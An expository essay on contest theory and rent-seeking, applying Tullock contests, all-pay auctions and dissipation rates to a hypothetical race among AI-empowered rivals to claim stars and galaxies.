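# Contest theory and the cost of competing for cosmic resources

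## Contests, rents and the stars as a prize

Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies rivals who spend resources to win a prize and cannot recover what they spend. Examples include firms lobbying for a licence, parties campaigning for office and armies fighting over land. Economists worry about contests because the rivals may together use up much of what they are competing for, and under some conditions all of it. A few writers have extended that worry to the stars and galaxies that a spacefaring civilisation could reach.

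### A small contest

Suppose two firms lobby for a single licence worth 100, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total lobbying spending. If each spends 25, each has a 50% chance of winning. Each firm's expected winnings are therefore 50, which leaves an expected net gain of 25 after lobbying.

Neither firm can do better by changing only its own spending, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium. If one firm cut its spending to 15, it would win 37.5 per cent of the time and expect a gain of 22.5. If it raised its spending to 35, it would win about 58 per cent of the time and expect a gain of about 23.3. Together the firms spend 50 to settle who gets 100, so the contest uses up half the value of the prize.

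Both firms would have done much better if each had spent only 1. Their odds would have been the same, and they would have kept 98 between them. But if one firm spends only 1, the other can spend 9, win nine times in ten and expect to gain 81 instead of 49. Low spending is therefore hard to sustain without some way to enforce promises.

The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* defines a contest as a situation in which several agents compete for a prize through costly actions. The value of the prize is written V. Effort is whatever rivals spend on winning, such as money, labour, weapons or time. The success function converts each rival's effort into its chance of winning or, if the prize can be divided, its share. In the example, this function is a firm's own spending divided by total spending. Other functions give more weight to a small lead, which changes how much rivals spend.

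For most purposes, a 10 per cent chance of the whole prize is equivalent to a certain 10 per cent share of it. Hillman and Long (2017) point out in *The social cost of contestable benefits* that the two differ for a rival that dislikes risk. The difference matters for a prize like the stars, which could be split among rivals or taken entirely by one of them.

The dissipation rate, D, is total spending by all the rivals divided by the value of the prize:

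D = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / V

Here x₁ is the first rival's spending, x₂ the second's, and so on. In the licence example D is 0.5. When D is 1, the rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth, which is full dissipation. A D above 1 is over-dissipation.

A high D is not always bad. Corchón's *The theory of contests*

separates contests that yield nothing of value to society, such as a fight over monopoly rights, from contests that produce something useful along the way, such as research races. A planner who cared about welfare would shut down many of the first kind and might subsidise the second.

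### Transfers and real costs

D measures waste only if the spending uses something up. Theft is the standard example. When a thief takes 100 from a victim, the money is transferred and society's total is unchanged. The hours the thief spent planning and the lock the victim bought are real losses, because those resources could have produced something else. Hillman and Long stress that the loss comes before the theft, while would-be thieves are still competing to be the one who succeeds.

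The same test applies to any contest. If the firms in the example pay their 50 to lobbyists who would otherwise have done productive work, society loses that work. If they hand the 50 to an official, somebody still has the money, and the loss looks like zero. (It usually isn't, for reasons that took economists some time to work out.)

### How economists came to count the loss

John Stuart Mill lamented how much of the world's effort and talent goes into "merely neutralizing one another", a line that Lasso de la Vega, Volij and Weinschelbaum quote as a forerunner of the modern theory. Formal work began in the 1960s with a puzzle about monopoly.

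When a monopolist raises its price, some buyers go without, and their loss benefits nobody. Others pay the higher price, and their loss is the monopolist's gain. Economists counted only the first loss as a cost to society, and their estimates of it were tiny. Arnold Harberger's estimate for the United States, published in 1954, was 0.07 per cent of gross national product. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls how awkward such numbers were for a profession that had spent decades denouncing monopoly. Harvey Leibenstein proposed one explanation, that firms sheltered from competition grow slack and let their costs rise.

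Gordon Tullock reasoned that a firm will spend money to gain a monopoly as long as it still makes a profit. If it can secure a monopoly profit of $100 by spending $99 to force its competitors out, it will do so, and proper accounts will show a profit of $1. The other $99 goes into winning and keeping the monopoly, a cost no one had been counting.

Tullock made the argument in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, which appeared in 1967 after two journals rejected it as wrong and a third rejected it as already well known. A referee advised him to cut the part about theft. Tullock thought that part was essential because both the thief and the victim invest resources in trying to influence the outcome, as a would-be monopolist and the consumers who resist it might.

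Few people read the paper. The idea spread after 1974, when Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* named it and estimated the sums involved. "Rent" is an older word for a prize that exists whether or not anyone competes for it. Krueger's main example was import licences. Where a government limits imports, a licence holder can buy at the world price and sell at the higher domestic one. She estimated that all such government-made rents in India in 1964 were worth 7.3 per cent of national income, most of it from import licences. For Turkey in 1968, she put the rents from import licences alone at about 15 per cent of gross national product.

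Those figures are the size of the prize. To work out the cost of competing for it, Krueger described how people compete. Where officials handed out licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms had a reason to build capacity they did not need. Where officials divided licences among all applicants, too many small importers set up in business. In her model, the cost of the competition equals the value of the rents. Suppose a farm worker earns 10 a day, 100 workers are enough to distribute the country's imports, and restrictions make that trade worth 1,500 a day. People leave the farms to seek licences until average earnings in the trade fall to 10, which happens when 150 people are in it. The extra 50 add nothing to distribution, and the farm work they gave up was worth 500. The rent is also 500, which is the 1,500 the trade brings in minus the 1,000 that the labour of distribution is worth.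 Krueger noted that this result overstates the lost output somewhat if each additional farm worker produces less than the one before.

She also discussed bribes. If official posts bring in bribes, people will compete for the posts by taking degrees they would not otherwise want, or by staying unemployed while they wait for an appointment. The bribe itself is a transfer, but competing to receive it uses up real resources.

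In *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974; final version 1975), Posner went further and treated the whole rent as the measure of the loss. This required assuming that anyone can compete to become a monopolist, so that the expected profit from trying is zero, and that the resources used in trying do not become more expensive as more people want them. In his example, ten firms with equal chances compete for a monopoly worth $1 million, and each spends $100,000. The winner looks hugely profitable while the nine losers bear nine-tenths of the cost, which helps to explain why the cost had escaped notice.

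Posner saw that the form of the contest matters as well as its size. At the time, American television licences went to whichever applicant made the best case at a formal hearing, and applicants spent heavily on those hearings. An auction would turn most of that spending into a transfer to the public.

If Posner's assumptions hold, an economist can infer the loss from the value of the prize without observing anyone's spending. This convenience made the method popular, but it is also the method's weak point. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, report the economist Franklin Fisher's objection that equating the rent with the loss assumes competition that may not exist. Connections or inside knowledge often limit a contest to a handful of rivals. Hillman and Samet show that even a few rivals can spend, on average, as much as the whole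 prize is worth if the highest spender always wins. But in the two-firm example above, where higher spending only improves the odds, Posner's method would give a loss of 100 when the true figure is 50. Only some contests produce full dissipation, so it has to be shown for each one.

### The stars as a prize

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, puts the number of stars that an advanced civilisation might want to reach at roughly 10¹⁰ in the galaxy, 10¹⁵ in a supercluster (a large grouping of galaxies) and 10²² in the reachable universe. These are orders of magnitude, and the first is on the low side, since astronomers usually put the Milky Way at 100 billion stars or more. Even so, they show how much depends on the value of D. If rivals for the reachable universe wasted only 1 per cent of it, they would lose 10²⁰ stars, or ten billion galaxies on Sandberg's count.

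Only part of the universe is reachable, because nothing travels faster than light and the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away. Sandberg puts the limit at about 4.7 billion parsecs (15 billion light-years) for a traveller moving at practically the speed of light, and slower travellers reach less. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so about half of everything within that limit lies in the outermost fifth of the distance. A rival that wants a large share therefore has to travel fast.

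The value of a star also depends on when its owner uses it. Sandberg, drawing on earlier work with colleagues, argues that most of the value lies in the very far future, and that using resources too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰. That figure depends on assumptions about what the resources are for. But if it is anywhere close to right, rivals who burn matter in a race today lose far more than its present usefulness suggests.

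Space also lacks the institutions present in the earlier cases. A ministry created the rents that Krueger studied, and it could have ended the contest by lifting the import limits. Posner's auction requires a seller with the right to sell. The stars would be valuable under any policy, and they have no owner to pay, so rivals cannot turn their spending into a transfer unless they first create a recipient. There is also no enforcer, and a message to a galaxy a billion light-years away takes at least a billion years to arrive. Sandberg concludes that the ability to enforce coordination disappears over such distances, and that having bad ground rules, or none, when the parties separate could lead to major waste.

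Sandberg does not think waste is inevitable. The economist Robin Hanson warned of "burning the cosmic commons", in which settlers at an expanding frontier are driven to put more and more of what they find into further expansion. Sandberg's calculations led him to doubt that large-scale settlement must consume a significant part of the resources it reaches. They disagree largely because Hanson describes a contest with many short hops, while Sandberg describes one with a few long hops.

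### What AI-empowered rivals change

Nobody can enter this contest with present-day industry. The likely entrants are AI-empowered actors: states, firms, people or AI systems that use advanced AI to plan, build and negotiate. Sandberg assumes civilisations that can automate every activity found in nature and launch probes that use local material to copy themselves on arrival. With such industry, labour stops being the main limit on effort. Rivals compete using matter and energy, and each star system a rival takes can give it more of both.

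How much a contestant will spend to win also depends on how heavily it discounts the future. Someone who discounts at 1 per cent a year values a prize of 100 that arrives in a thousand years at about 0.005 today, and would spend almost nothing to win it. An AI system, or an institution that relies on one, might plan over millions of years with little or no discounting. The same stars would then be worth competing for now, so longer horizons could create a contest that would not start among less patient rivals.

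Other effects of AI could reduce this waste. The two firms in the licence example wasted 50 because neither could count on the other to spend 1. If AI systems could open their plans or their workings to inspection, or bind their successors to a bargain, rivals might be able to make credible promises that people and governments cannot. It is uncertain whether such methods would work between rivals with strong reasons to cheat. If they did, the best time to use them would be before the rivals left, while each could still check on the other.

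All of this makes it risky to quote a single dissipation rate, D, for "the cosmic contest". Two governments on Earth that compete to launch first are in one contest. Two fleets bound for the same star are in another, with a different success function. Settlers at a frontier thousands of years later are in a third, and an attack on a system that someone already holds is a fourth. Each contest has its own rivals, its own V and its own limits on spending, so D has to be estimated separately for each.

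## When rivals spend the whole prize: Tullock contests and all-pay auctions

In the licence example, two firms competing for a prize of 100 spent 50 between them. That result depended on the number of firms and on the rule that each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. The waste grows with more firms or a rule that gives more weight to a small lead, and some combinations raise D to 1.

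### The Tullock contest

In 1980 Gordon Tullock generalised the rule by adding an exponent. If rival i spends xᵢ, its chance of winning is

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

The exponent r measures how decisive the contest is. If one rival spends twice as much as another, its odds of beating that rival are 2 to 1 when r is 1, 4 to 1 when r is 2, and 8 to 1 when r is 3. When r is 0, spending makes no difference. As r grows without limit, the highest spender becomes certain to win.

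Economists use this rule partly because it is easy to work with, but there is also a principled case for it. Corchón describes a proof by Stergios Skaperdas that a success function must take this form if it meets six conditions:

- Any rival that spends something has some chance of winning.
- Spending more raises a rival's own chance and lowers everyone else's.
- Only the amounts matter, and not who spends them.
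- Outsiders who take no part have no effect.
- When one rival drops out, the relative odds among the others stay the same.
- The units do not matter, so counting in cents instead of dollars changes nothing.

Corchón finds the condition about dropouts debatable. In his example, three teams play in a league, and the third team sometimes beats the first so badly that the second wins the title. The first team wins the league half the time when the third team plays, and always when it doesn't. A third army could change the odds in a war between two others in the same way.

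### What each rival spends

Suppose n equal rivals compete, and each cares only about its average gain. Write S for the sum of all the xʳ terms. Rival i's expected profit is then

V · xᵢʳ / S − xᵢ

One more unit of spending raises the rival's chance of winning by r · xᵢʳ⁻¹ · (S − xᵢʳ) / S². The rival should keep spending until that increase, multiplied by the value of the prize, is worth exactly the one unit it costs:

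V · r · xᵢʳ⁻¹ · (S − xᵢʳ) / S² = 1

Because the rivals are equal, we can look for an equilibrium in which they all spend the same amount, x. In that case S = n · xʳ, and the other rivals account for (n − 1) · xʳ of it. After substitution most of the powers of x cancel, which leaves

V · r · (n − 1) / (n² · x) = 1

and therefore

x = r(n − 1)V / n²

All n rivals together spend n times this amount. Dividing by V gives the dissipation rate:

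D = r(n − 1) / n

With two rivals and r = 1, this matches the licence example. The table shows what happens as more rivals join while r stays at 1.

| Rivals (n) | Each rival spends | D | Each rival's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of V | 0.50 | 25% of V |
| 3 | 22.2% of V | 0.67 | 11.1% of V |
| 10 | 9% of V | 0.90 | 1% of V |
| 100 | 0.99% of V | 0.99 | 0.01% of V |

As the number of rivals grows, each one spends less, but their total spending rises. With 100 rivals, almost none of the prize is left as profit, which is close to the zero profit Posner assumed.

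A large number of rivals does not always spend the whole prize, however. Corchón points out that as the number of rivals grows, total spending approaches r times V, which equals V only when r is 1. If r is 0.5, a hundred rivals together spend slightly less than half the value of the prize.

The formula also contains no term for the price of effort, so cheaper technology does not reduce D in this model. If automation halves the cost of building a probe, each rival builds twice as many, spends the same amount as before and has the same chance of winning.

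### Why the formula fails when r is high

For two rivals and r = 3, the formula gives D = 1.5. Tullock gave much attention to such cases, in which rivals appeared to spend more than the prize was worth. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) showed in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* that these cases are not equilibria.

For example, with a prize of 100, the formula has each rival spend 75 for an even chance of winning, so each expects to lose 25. A rival that spends 70 or 80 instead expects to lose about 25.2, so the condition used in the derivation holds, because it only compares neighbouring amounts. But a rival would do far better by spending nothing, since it would then avoid the loss entirely.

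If one rival drops to zero, the other has no reason to keep spending 75, since a token amount is enough to win. The first rival can then outspend that token amount, and spending climbs again, so no pair of fixed amounts is stable.

The formula works only while the rivals' expected profit is not negative. That profit is V(n − r(n − 1)) / n², so the limit is

r ≤ n / (n − 1)

For two rivals the limit is 2. It falls to 1.5 for three rivals and to about 1.11 for ten.

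Above the limit, equal rivals can reach a symmetric equilibrium only by choosing their spending at random, according to fixed probabilities. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, as opposed to a pure strategy, in which a rival commits to one amount. (A government need not roll dice for the idea to apply. It is enough that its rivals cannot predict what it will spend.)

Baye and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium exists for two rivals at every r above 2, and that together the rivals spend the entire prize on average if they can choose any amount. If they must spend in whole units, D can fall below 1, but by no more than 2 divided by the number of units in the prize. In an early laboratory test, Edward Millner and Michael Pratt compared their subjects' spending at r = 3 with a prediction of 150 per cent of the prize. The prize was worth 80 units, so the correct prediction was between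 97.5 and 100 per cent.

*From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2021) combines results from several papers to cover any number of rivals. In the symmetric equilibrium, D equals r(n − 1)/n until r reaches n/(n − 1), and it equals 1 for any larger r. This threshold is highest with two rivals, where it equals 2, so once r reaches 2, any group of two or more rivals spends the whole prize on average.

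With three or more rivals and r below 2, less wasteful equilibria can exist alongside the symmetric one. For example, if there are three rivals, r is 1.6, and two of them each spend 40 per cent of V, the third would expect a loss from entering, so it stays out and D is 0.8. The model does not determine which rival stays out.

Ewerhart (2014), in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*, showed that for two rivals and any finite r above 2, each rival chooses its spending at random from an infinite series of separate amounts that shrink towards zero. At r = 2.5, a rival spends about 56 per cent of V on 89 per cent of occasions, about 7 per cent of V on 9 per cent of occasions, and still less the rest of the time. It never spends an amount in between, such as 30 per cent of V, because that would be too little to match a serious effort and more than needed against a token one, which Ewerhart calls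 a cost of being "halfhearted".

### The all-pay auction

When r is infinite, the highest spender always wins and everyone pays, which makes the contest an all-pay auction. A race to a single star system would come close to this if the side that spent more always arrived first and the first to arrive kept everything. Breakdowns and other accidents would make the outcome depend less on spending.

In an all-pay auction, too, no pair of fixed bids is stable. Suppose two rivals each bid 50 for a prize of 100. Either could bid 51 and win for certain, so the bids climb. By the time both bid 100, each expects to lose 50 and would do better to bid nothing. If one drops out, the other needs only a token bid, and the bids start climbing again.

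Hillman and Samet solve the problem with a mixed strategy. Let F(x) be the chance that the other rival bids x or less. A bid of x then wins with probability F(x) and yields an expected profit of

F(x) · V − x

A rival will choose at random among several bids only if they are equally profitable, since otherwise it would pick the best one every time. Bids close to zero almost always lose, so they earn roughly nothing. Every other bid in use must therefore earn nothing as well:

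F(x) · V − x = 0, so F(x) = x / V

Under this formula, a bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and V. With a prize of 100, a bid of 30 wins 30 per cent of the time, so it brings in 30 on average, which is what it costs. A bid of 80 wins 80 per cent of the time and also breaks even on average. The average bid is half of V, so the two rivals together spend V on average. D is therefore 1, and neither rival expects a profit.

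With n rivals, a bid must beat n − 1 others, and the same reasoning gives F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ = x/V. The average bid falls to V/n, so the total is still V. When there are many rivals, most bids are very small. With ten rivals, half of all bids are below 0.2 per cent of V, and occasional large bids make up most of the total.

Some potential rivals may stay out of the contest. In a Tullock contest with r = 1, limiting the field to two rivals halves the loss compared with a very large field. In an all-pay auction, a smaller field does not reduce the loss as long as at least two rivals remain. Only a few actors might be able to compete for the stars, but if that contest works like an all-pay auction, their small number would not reduce the waste.

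A minimum bid changes the result a little. Suppose the prize is 100 and the minimum bid is 20. Each of two rivals then stays out 20 per cent of the time, both stay out 4 per cent of the time, and average total spending falls to 96. As the number of rivals grows, it falls towards 80. Hillman and Samet treat the prize as lost when nobody bids, though an unclaimed star would still be there for a later contest. Under their assumption, average spending still equals the average value of what the rivals win.

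Some contests have an organiser who wants as much effort as possible, such as a firm running a sales competition. Deng and colleagues asked what happens when several organisers compete for the same contestants. If all of them run Tullock contests and can choose r, setting r at 2 or more is a best choice for each organiser, whatever the others do, even though one might expect them to offer gentler contests to attract entrants. Contestants end up with as little as possible. An organiser who regarded the effort as waste would want a low r.

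### Spending more than the prize is worth

Expected total spending cannot exceed V in any equilibrium of these models, whatever the value of r. Baye and colleagues prove this for two rivals, and the argument works for any number. A rival can always spend nothing and lose nothing, so no rival's expected profit can be negative. The expected profits add up to V minus expected total spending, and this sum cannot be negative either, so expected total spending is at most V. The argument needs only one property of the success function, that somebody always wins the prize.

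This limit applies to the average, and a single contest can exceed it. In an all-pay auction for a prize of 100, two rivals might bid 70 and 60, for a total of 130. With two rivals, such overspending occurs in half of contests. As the number of rivals grows without limit, that share falls towards about 44 per cent.

In less decisive contests, overspending can be more common but smaller. At r = 2.5, both rivals choose their highest amount about 79 per cent of the time, and they then spend a combined 111 per cent or so of V. Ewerhart found that the probability of overspending approaches 1 as r falls towards 2, because each rival then almost always spends slightly more than half of V.

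Average spending is a good guide to actual spending if rivals contest billions of star systems separately, since high and low totals will largely cancel out. If one contest decides who gets everything, total spending could be well above or below V.

Hillman and Samet compare the all-pay auction with a war of attrition, in which rivals keep paying until only one is left. When rivals are equal, their total spending averages V in both contests. But in a war of attrition, a single rival can spend more than the prize is worth, which never happens in an all-pay auction. This is because a rival can't recover past spending, so at each stage it may be worth paying a little more for the chance that the other side is about to quit.

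The limit on average spending also depends on what the rivals believe. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2024) examines rivals that overestimate their chances of winning. Overconfidence lowers spending on both sides when there are two otherwise equal rivals, but with three or more it can raise total spending above the value of the prize. The proof of the limit fails in this case because the rivals' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100 per cent. Each rival can expect a profit even though the group is certain to make a loss.

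The proof also requires that a losing rival loses only what it has spent. Suppose the winner gains 100 and the loser forfeits 60 of what it already had. Winning is then 160 better than losing, and this difference is called the stake. In an all-pay auction with two equal rivals, each bids 80 on average, so together they spend 160 on a prize of 100, and D is 1.6. Neither can avoid a loss by spending nothing, because it would then forfeit the 60. Hillman and Samet cite a model by Elie Appelbaum and Eliakim Katz that produces over-dissipation for a similar reason, because the losers pay for the winner's prize and also suffer further losses.

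### When extra effort becomes more expensive

The analysis so far assumes that each unit of effort costs the same, but often each additional unit costs more than the last. At speeds well below that of light, for example, doubling a ship's speed takes four times the energy.

Suppose that effort e costs eᵏ, so that a higher k means costs rise more steeply. A rival that spends z can then buy effort of z to the power 1/k. In the success function this effort counts for z to the power r/k. The contest is therefore the same as an ordinary Tullock contest with a decisiveness of r/k, and the earlier formula becomes

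D = (r/k)(n − 1) / n

The same result follows from the general condition for equilibrium in Corchón's survey. Spending here means the cost of the effort, which is what the rivals give up. The formula holds if r/k is at most n/(n − 1).

For two rivals and r = 1, D is 0.5 when k is 1, 0.25 when k is 2, and about 0.17 when k is 3. When k is 2, even an unlimited number of rivals would waste no more than half the prize. Rivals spend less as k rises because each further improvement in their odds costs more than the last.

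Steep costs help less when the contest is very decisive. With k at 2, two rivals still spend the whole prize on average once r reaches 4. In an all-pay auction r is infinite, and dividing it by k leaves it infinite. If the fastest ship always wins, the rivals will spend as much on speed as the prize is worth, however steeply the energy needed rises with speed.

### When the size of the prize matters

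None of these formulas for D contains V, so equal rivals in a Tullock contest waste the same fraction of a prize whether it is one star or a galaxy. This follows from the condition that units do not matter. If every rival doubles its spending, nobody's chance of winning changes, so a prize twice as large attracts twice the spending.

D does depend on the prize in a model from *Success functions in large contests* (Azrieli and Chambers, 2024). The model has so many rivals that no single one affects the result. Each rival's performance is its effort plus a random amount of luck. A fixed share s of the rivals, those whose performance is above a cutoff, each win a prize V. Effort e costs Ae², where A is a constant.

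An extra unit of effort raises a rival's chance of passing the cutoff by an amount f, which depends on how luck varies. The extra unit is worth fV and costs 2Ae, so rivals choose e = fV/(2A). Each of them then spends f²V²/(4A). The prizes are worth sV per rival, which gives

D = f²V / (4As)

Waste now rises in proportion to the prize. Suppose half the rivals win, A is 1, and luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. D is then about 0.16 when V is 2, 0.32 when V is 4, and 0.64 when V is 8.

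The difference arises because luck has a fixed size in this model. As the prize grows, rivals put in more effort, so a given proportional lead becomes larger relative to luck and the contest becomes more decisive. The quadratic cost does not explain the difference, since D is still independent of V in a Tullock contest with quadratic costs.

Azrieli and Chambers add that D exceeds 1 once the prize is large enough. The formula gives that result, but it cannot hold in equilibrium if rivals are free to stay out, because they would all expect a loss. It is safer to conclude that waste rises with the prize until rivals start to drop out.

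Which model is closer to the truth matters a great deal for a prize as large as the stars. If chance shifts arrival times in a race by a few years however much rivals spend, a more valuable destination should lead to more waste. If the effect of chance instead grows in proportion to the rivals' efforts, the size of the prize should not matter.

Outside the Tullock family, too, greater decisiveness does not always mean greater waste. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, study a two-player contest with a different success function, in which extra effort by the leader can make the trailing rival's effort less effective (suppression) or more effective (empowerment). In a patent race, for example, strong patents let the leading firm shut out its competitor, while weak ones let the competitor learn from the leader's discoveries.

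A Tullock contest involves only suppression, and the all-pay auction is its extreme form. When Sorokin and Matros allow both suppression and empowerment, and each side knows the other's costs, spending is highest at a moderate degree of suppression and falls when suppression is weaker or stronger. Uncertainty about a rival's costs lowers effort under suppression and raises it under empowerment.

### The assumptions behind full dissipation

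Real spending on lobbying is often far below the value of the prize, a puzzle that economists call the Tullock paradox. Alex Dickson and co-authors list several explanations from earlier work. Rivals may dislike risk, value the prize differently, or not know how many others are competing. Hillman and Samet show that rivals who dislike risk together spend less than the prize is worth in an all-pay auction, however many enter.

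Rivals may also be groups whose members leave the work to one another. In Corchón's survey, if everyone in a group benefits fully from a win and each unit of effort costs the same, a group of a thousand people puts in no more total effort than one person would.

Full dissipation requires either a decisive contest or, when r is about 1, a very large number of rivals. It also depends on five other assumptions.

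- The rivals are equal. They value the prize equally and are equally good at turning spending into a chance of winning. A large gap between them usually lowers spending on both sides.
- The prize is fixed. If effort adds to its value, as research might, part of the spending buys something useful. If the rivals fight over a star system and damage it, the loss is larger than their spending alone.
- The rivals have adequate budgets. In an all-pay auction each must sometimes bid close to V. If two rivals can each afford no more than a tenth of V, then D cannot exceed 0.2.
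- There is a single round, in which everyone chooses at the same time. Rivals that can watch each other and respond may spend more or less than the formulas predict.
- The rivals cannot bargain. In an all-pay auction between two equal rivals, each expects to gain nothing, so both would prefer almost any division of the prize that they could enforce.

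## How inequality, entry and the order of moves change the waste

The formulas for D apply to identical rivals, but rivals for the stars would probably differ in strength and in what they want. They would probably also join the contest at different times, watch one another and compete over several rounds. Some of these features reduce the waste, and others increase it.

### Unequal rivals

Suppose two rivals compete for a prize that the first values at v₁ = 1 and the second at v₂ = 0.5. In an all-pay auction, the second rival will never bid more than 0.5, because it would then lose money even if it won. The first rival can therefore win for certain with a bid just above 0.5 and keep a profit of about 0.5. As in the equal case, every bid it uses must earn the same profit. If F₂(x) is the chance that the second rival bids x or less, this means

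F₂(x) · v₁ − x = v₁ − v₂

The second rival expects no profit, so the first rival's bids must satisfy

F₁(x) · v₂ − x = 0

The first rival is thus equally likely to bid any amount between 0 and v₂, and it spends v₂/2 on average, or 0.25. Setting x to 0 in the upper equation shows that the second rival bids nothing with probability 1 − v₂/v₁, which here is half the time. Otherwise it also bids anywhere between 0 and v₂, so its average spending is v₂²/(2v₁), or 0.125. Together they spend

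v₂(v₁ + v₂) / (2v₁) = 0.375

In a Tullock contest with r = 1, the same condition for the best effort as before gives v₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)² for the first rival and v₂x₁ = (x₁ + x₂)² for the second. Solving the two together gives total spending of

v₁v₂ / (v₁ + v₂) = 0.333

The first rival spends 0.222, the second spends 0.111, and the first wins two times in three.

If both rivals had valued the prize at 1, they would have spent a total of 1 in the all-pay auction and 0.5 in the Tullock contest. Some of the fall reflects the second rival's lower valuation, but in the all-pay auction the gap between the valuations also reduces spending. Two rivals who both valued the prize at 0.5 would spend a total of 0.5, more than the unequal pair spends. Once v₁ is more than about 2.4 times v₂, rivals waste less in the all-pay auction than in the Tullock contest.

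Rivals can also differ in how much they achieve with each unit of spending. *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) calculates D for two rivals who value the prize equally, with r equal to 1. D is 0.5 if they are equally effective, 0.44 if one is twice as effective as the other, and about 0.17 if one is ten times as effective.

Extra rivals can undo this saving, depending on how effective they are. If one competitor is ten times as effective as everyone else, D stays at about 0.19 even against an unlimited number of weaker competitors. But if a second competitor matches the leader, the two spend half the prize and the weaker ones drop out. With many equally effective leaders, D approaches 1. So a single group with a large lead in AI could face many weaker competitors without much waste, while two groups with the same lead would waste far more.

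### Rivals who partly share values

A rival's stake is the difference, by its own values, between winning and losing. This stake is smaller if the rival also values what the other side would do with the prize. For example, two governments might both want to settle a galaxy with people who live good lives, and each might prefer the other's settlement to an empty galaxy.

Suppose a rival regards the other side's use of the prize as worth a share s of its own. If it wins with probability p and spends x, it expects

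pV + (1 − p)sV − x = sV + p(1 − s)V − x

Suppose a contestant values winning at V and its rival's victory at sV. It gets at least sV whoever wins, so it is competing only for the remaining (1 − s)V. For two equal rivals, D, the expected total spending as a share of V, falls to 1 − s in an all-pay auction and to (1 − s)/2 in a Tullock contest with r = 1. If each thinks the other's galaxy would be 80 per cent as good as its own, D is 0.2 in the all-pay auction and 0.1 in the Tullock contest. If each thinks the other's victory would be worse than an empty galaxy, s is negative and they spend more than they would out of pure self-interest.

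Only one rival may see value in the other's use of the prize. Suppose both value the prize at 1, but the second thinks the first's use would be half as good as its own. Their stakes are then 1 and 0.5, as in the earlier example. Together they spend 0.375 in the all-pay auction, where the more tolerant rival wins a quarter of the time, and 0.333 in the Tullock contest, where it wins a third of the time. Less is wasted than if neither valued the other's use, but the less tolerant rival gets more of the stars.

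### Free entry

In a Tullock contest with r = 1, each of n equal rivals expects a profit of V/n², so under free entry another rival always joins and D rises towards 1.

Rivals may also have to pay a fixed cost to enter, such as the price of building a launch industry. In Cornes and Hartley's model, potential rivals decide one after another whether to pay it, and those who do then compete in an ordinary contest. With a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 24, two rivals enter, because each expects 25 from the contest itself. A third would expect only 11, so it stays out. The two spend 50 on the contest and 48 on entry, so D, which counts both, is 0.98. Counting only the contest spending would give 0.5.

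Rivals also use up much of the prize when entry costs are less extreme. If exactly four rivals enter, they spend 75 on the contest itself, and the entry cost for each must be between 4 and 6.25, since otherwise a different number would have entered. Including entry costs, the four therefore spend at least 91 in total.

If the entry cost is slightly above 25, say 26, the second rival expects a loss and stays out. The first spends 26 and wins the prize unopposed, so D drops from 0.98 to 0.26. This requires the second rival to see that the first has entered. If both must decide at the same moment and neither has a reason to defer to the other, each enters about 99 per cent of the time and average spending returns to almost 100.

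Entry costs also use up the profit that remains among many rivals when r is below 1, because that profit attracts more entrants. Each of n rivals expects roughly (1 − r)V/n, so entry stops when n is about (1 − r)V divided by the entry cost. Total entry costs are then about (1 − r)V, the part of the prize that the contest leaves unspent. As the cost of entry approaches zero, D approaches 1 for any r up to 1. Cornes and Hartley show that this holds for unequal rivals too, as long as there are plenty of the most effective type, because only that type enters.

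Almost any entry cost is small compared with a prize as large as a galaxy. The number of entrants would then depend mainly on how many actors had the technology and whether they could stop others from starting.

### When rivals can see each other's efforts

A rival that moves first may try to discourage the others by spending visibly. In *Optimal sequential contests*, Hinnosaar (2024) studies Tullock contests with r = 1 in which equal rivals arrive in a fixed order and each chooses an effort once. He compares contests in which later rivals see earlier rivals' spending with contests in which they don't.

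Suppose three rivals compete for a prize of 1 and the third moves last. If the first two have spent 0.49 in total, the third does best to add 0.21, which brings the total to 0.70. If they have spent 0.64, it does best to add 0.16, for a total of 0.80. In general, the final total is the square root of what the first two spent. In this example, the third spends 0.05 less when the early rivals spend 0.15 more. This gives the early rivals a reason to spend more, but the third never cuts back by as much as they add, so the total rises.

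To solve the whole contest, Hinnosaar works backwards from the final total, X. Before the third rival moves, the others must have spent X². Before the second moves, the first must have spent X²(2X − 1). Before the first moves, the amount already spent must be

X²(6X² − 6X + 1)

Nobody has spent anything at that point, so this must equal zero. The solution that fits is total spending of X = 0.789, compared with 0.667 when the three choose without seeing each other's efforts. The first rival spends 0.36, the second 0.26 and the third 0.17.

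Early movers spend more and earn more than those who follow. Yet even the first rival earns only 0.096, less than the 0.111 each would earn if all efforts were hidden. The gap in total spending between visible and hidden efforts widens quickly as more rivals join.

| Rivals | Total spending, efforts hidden | Total spending, efforts visible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.789 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.908 |
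| 5 | 0.800 | 0.959 |
| 14 | 0.929 | above 0.9999 |

Five rivals who move in sequence spend more in total than 24 who move simultaneously, and 14 rivals in sequence spend more than 16,000 simultaneous ones. In a long sequence, the first rival spends about half the value of the prize, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Even a few serious competitors can therefore waste nearly the whole prize if they move in sequence.

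Two equal rivals are an exception. Hinnosaar (2018), an earlier version of the same paper, cites a proof that each spends 0.25 whether or not the second can see the first's effort. At that level, a small change in the first rival's effort doesn't change the second's best reply.

The order of moves matters again when two rivals have unequal stakes, say 1 and 0.5. If the stronger one moves first, it spends 0.5 and the weaker one gives up. If the weaker one moves first, it spends about 0.06 and the stronger one replies with about 0.19, for a total of 0.25. Both do better when the weaker one moves first than when they move at the same time, so they might settle on that order without any agreement.

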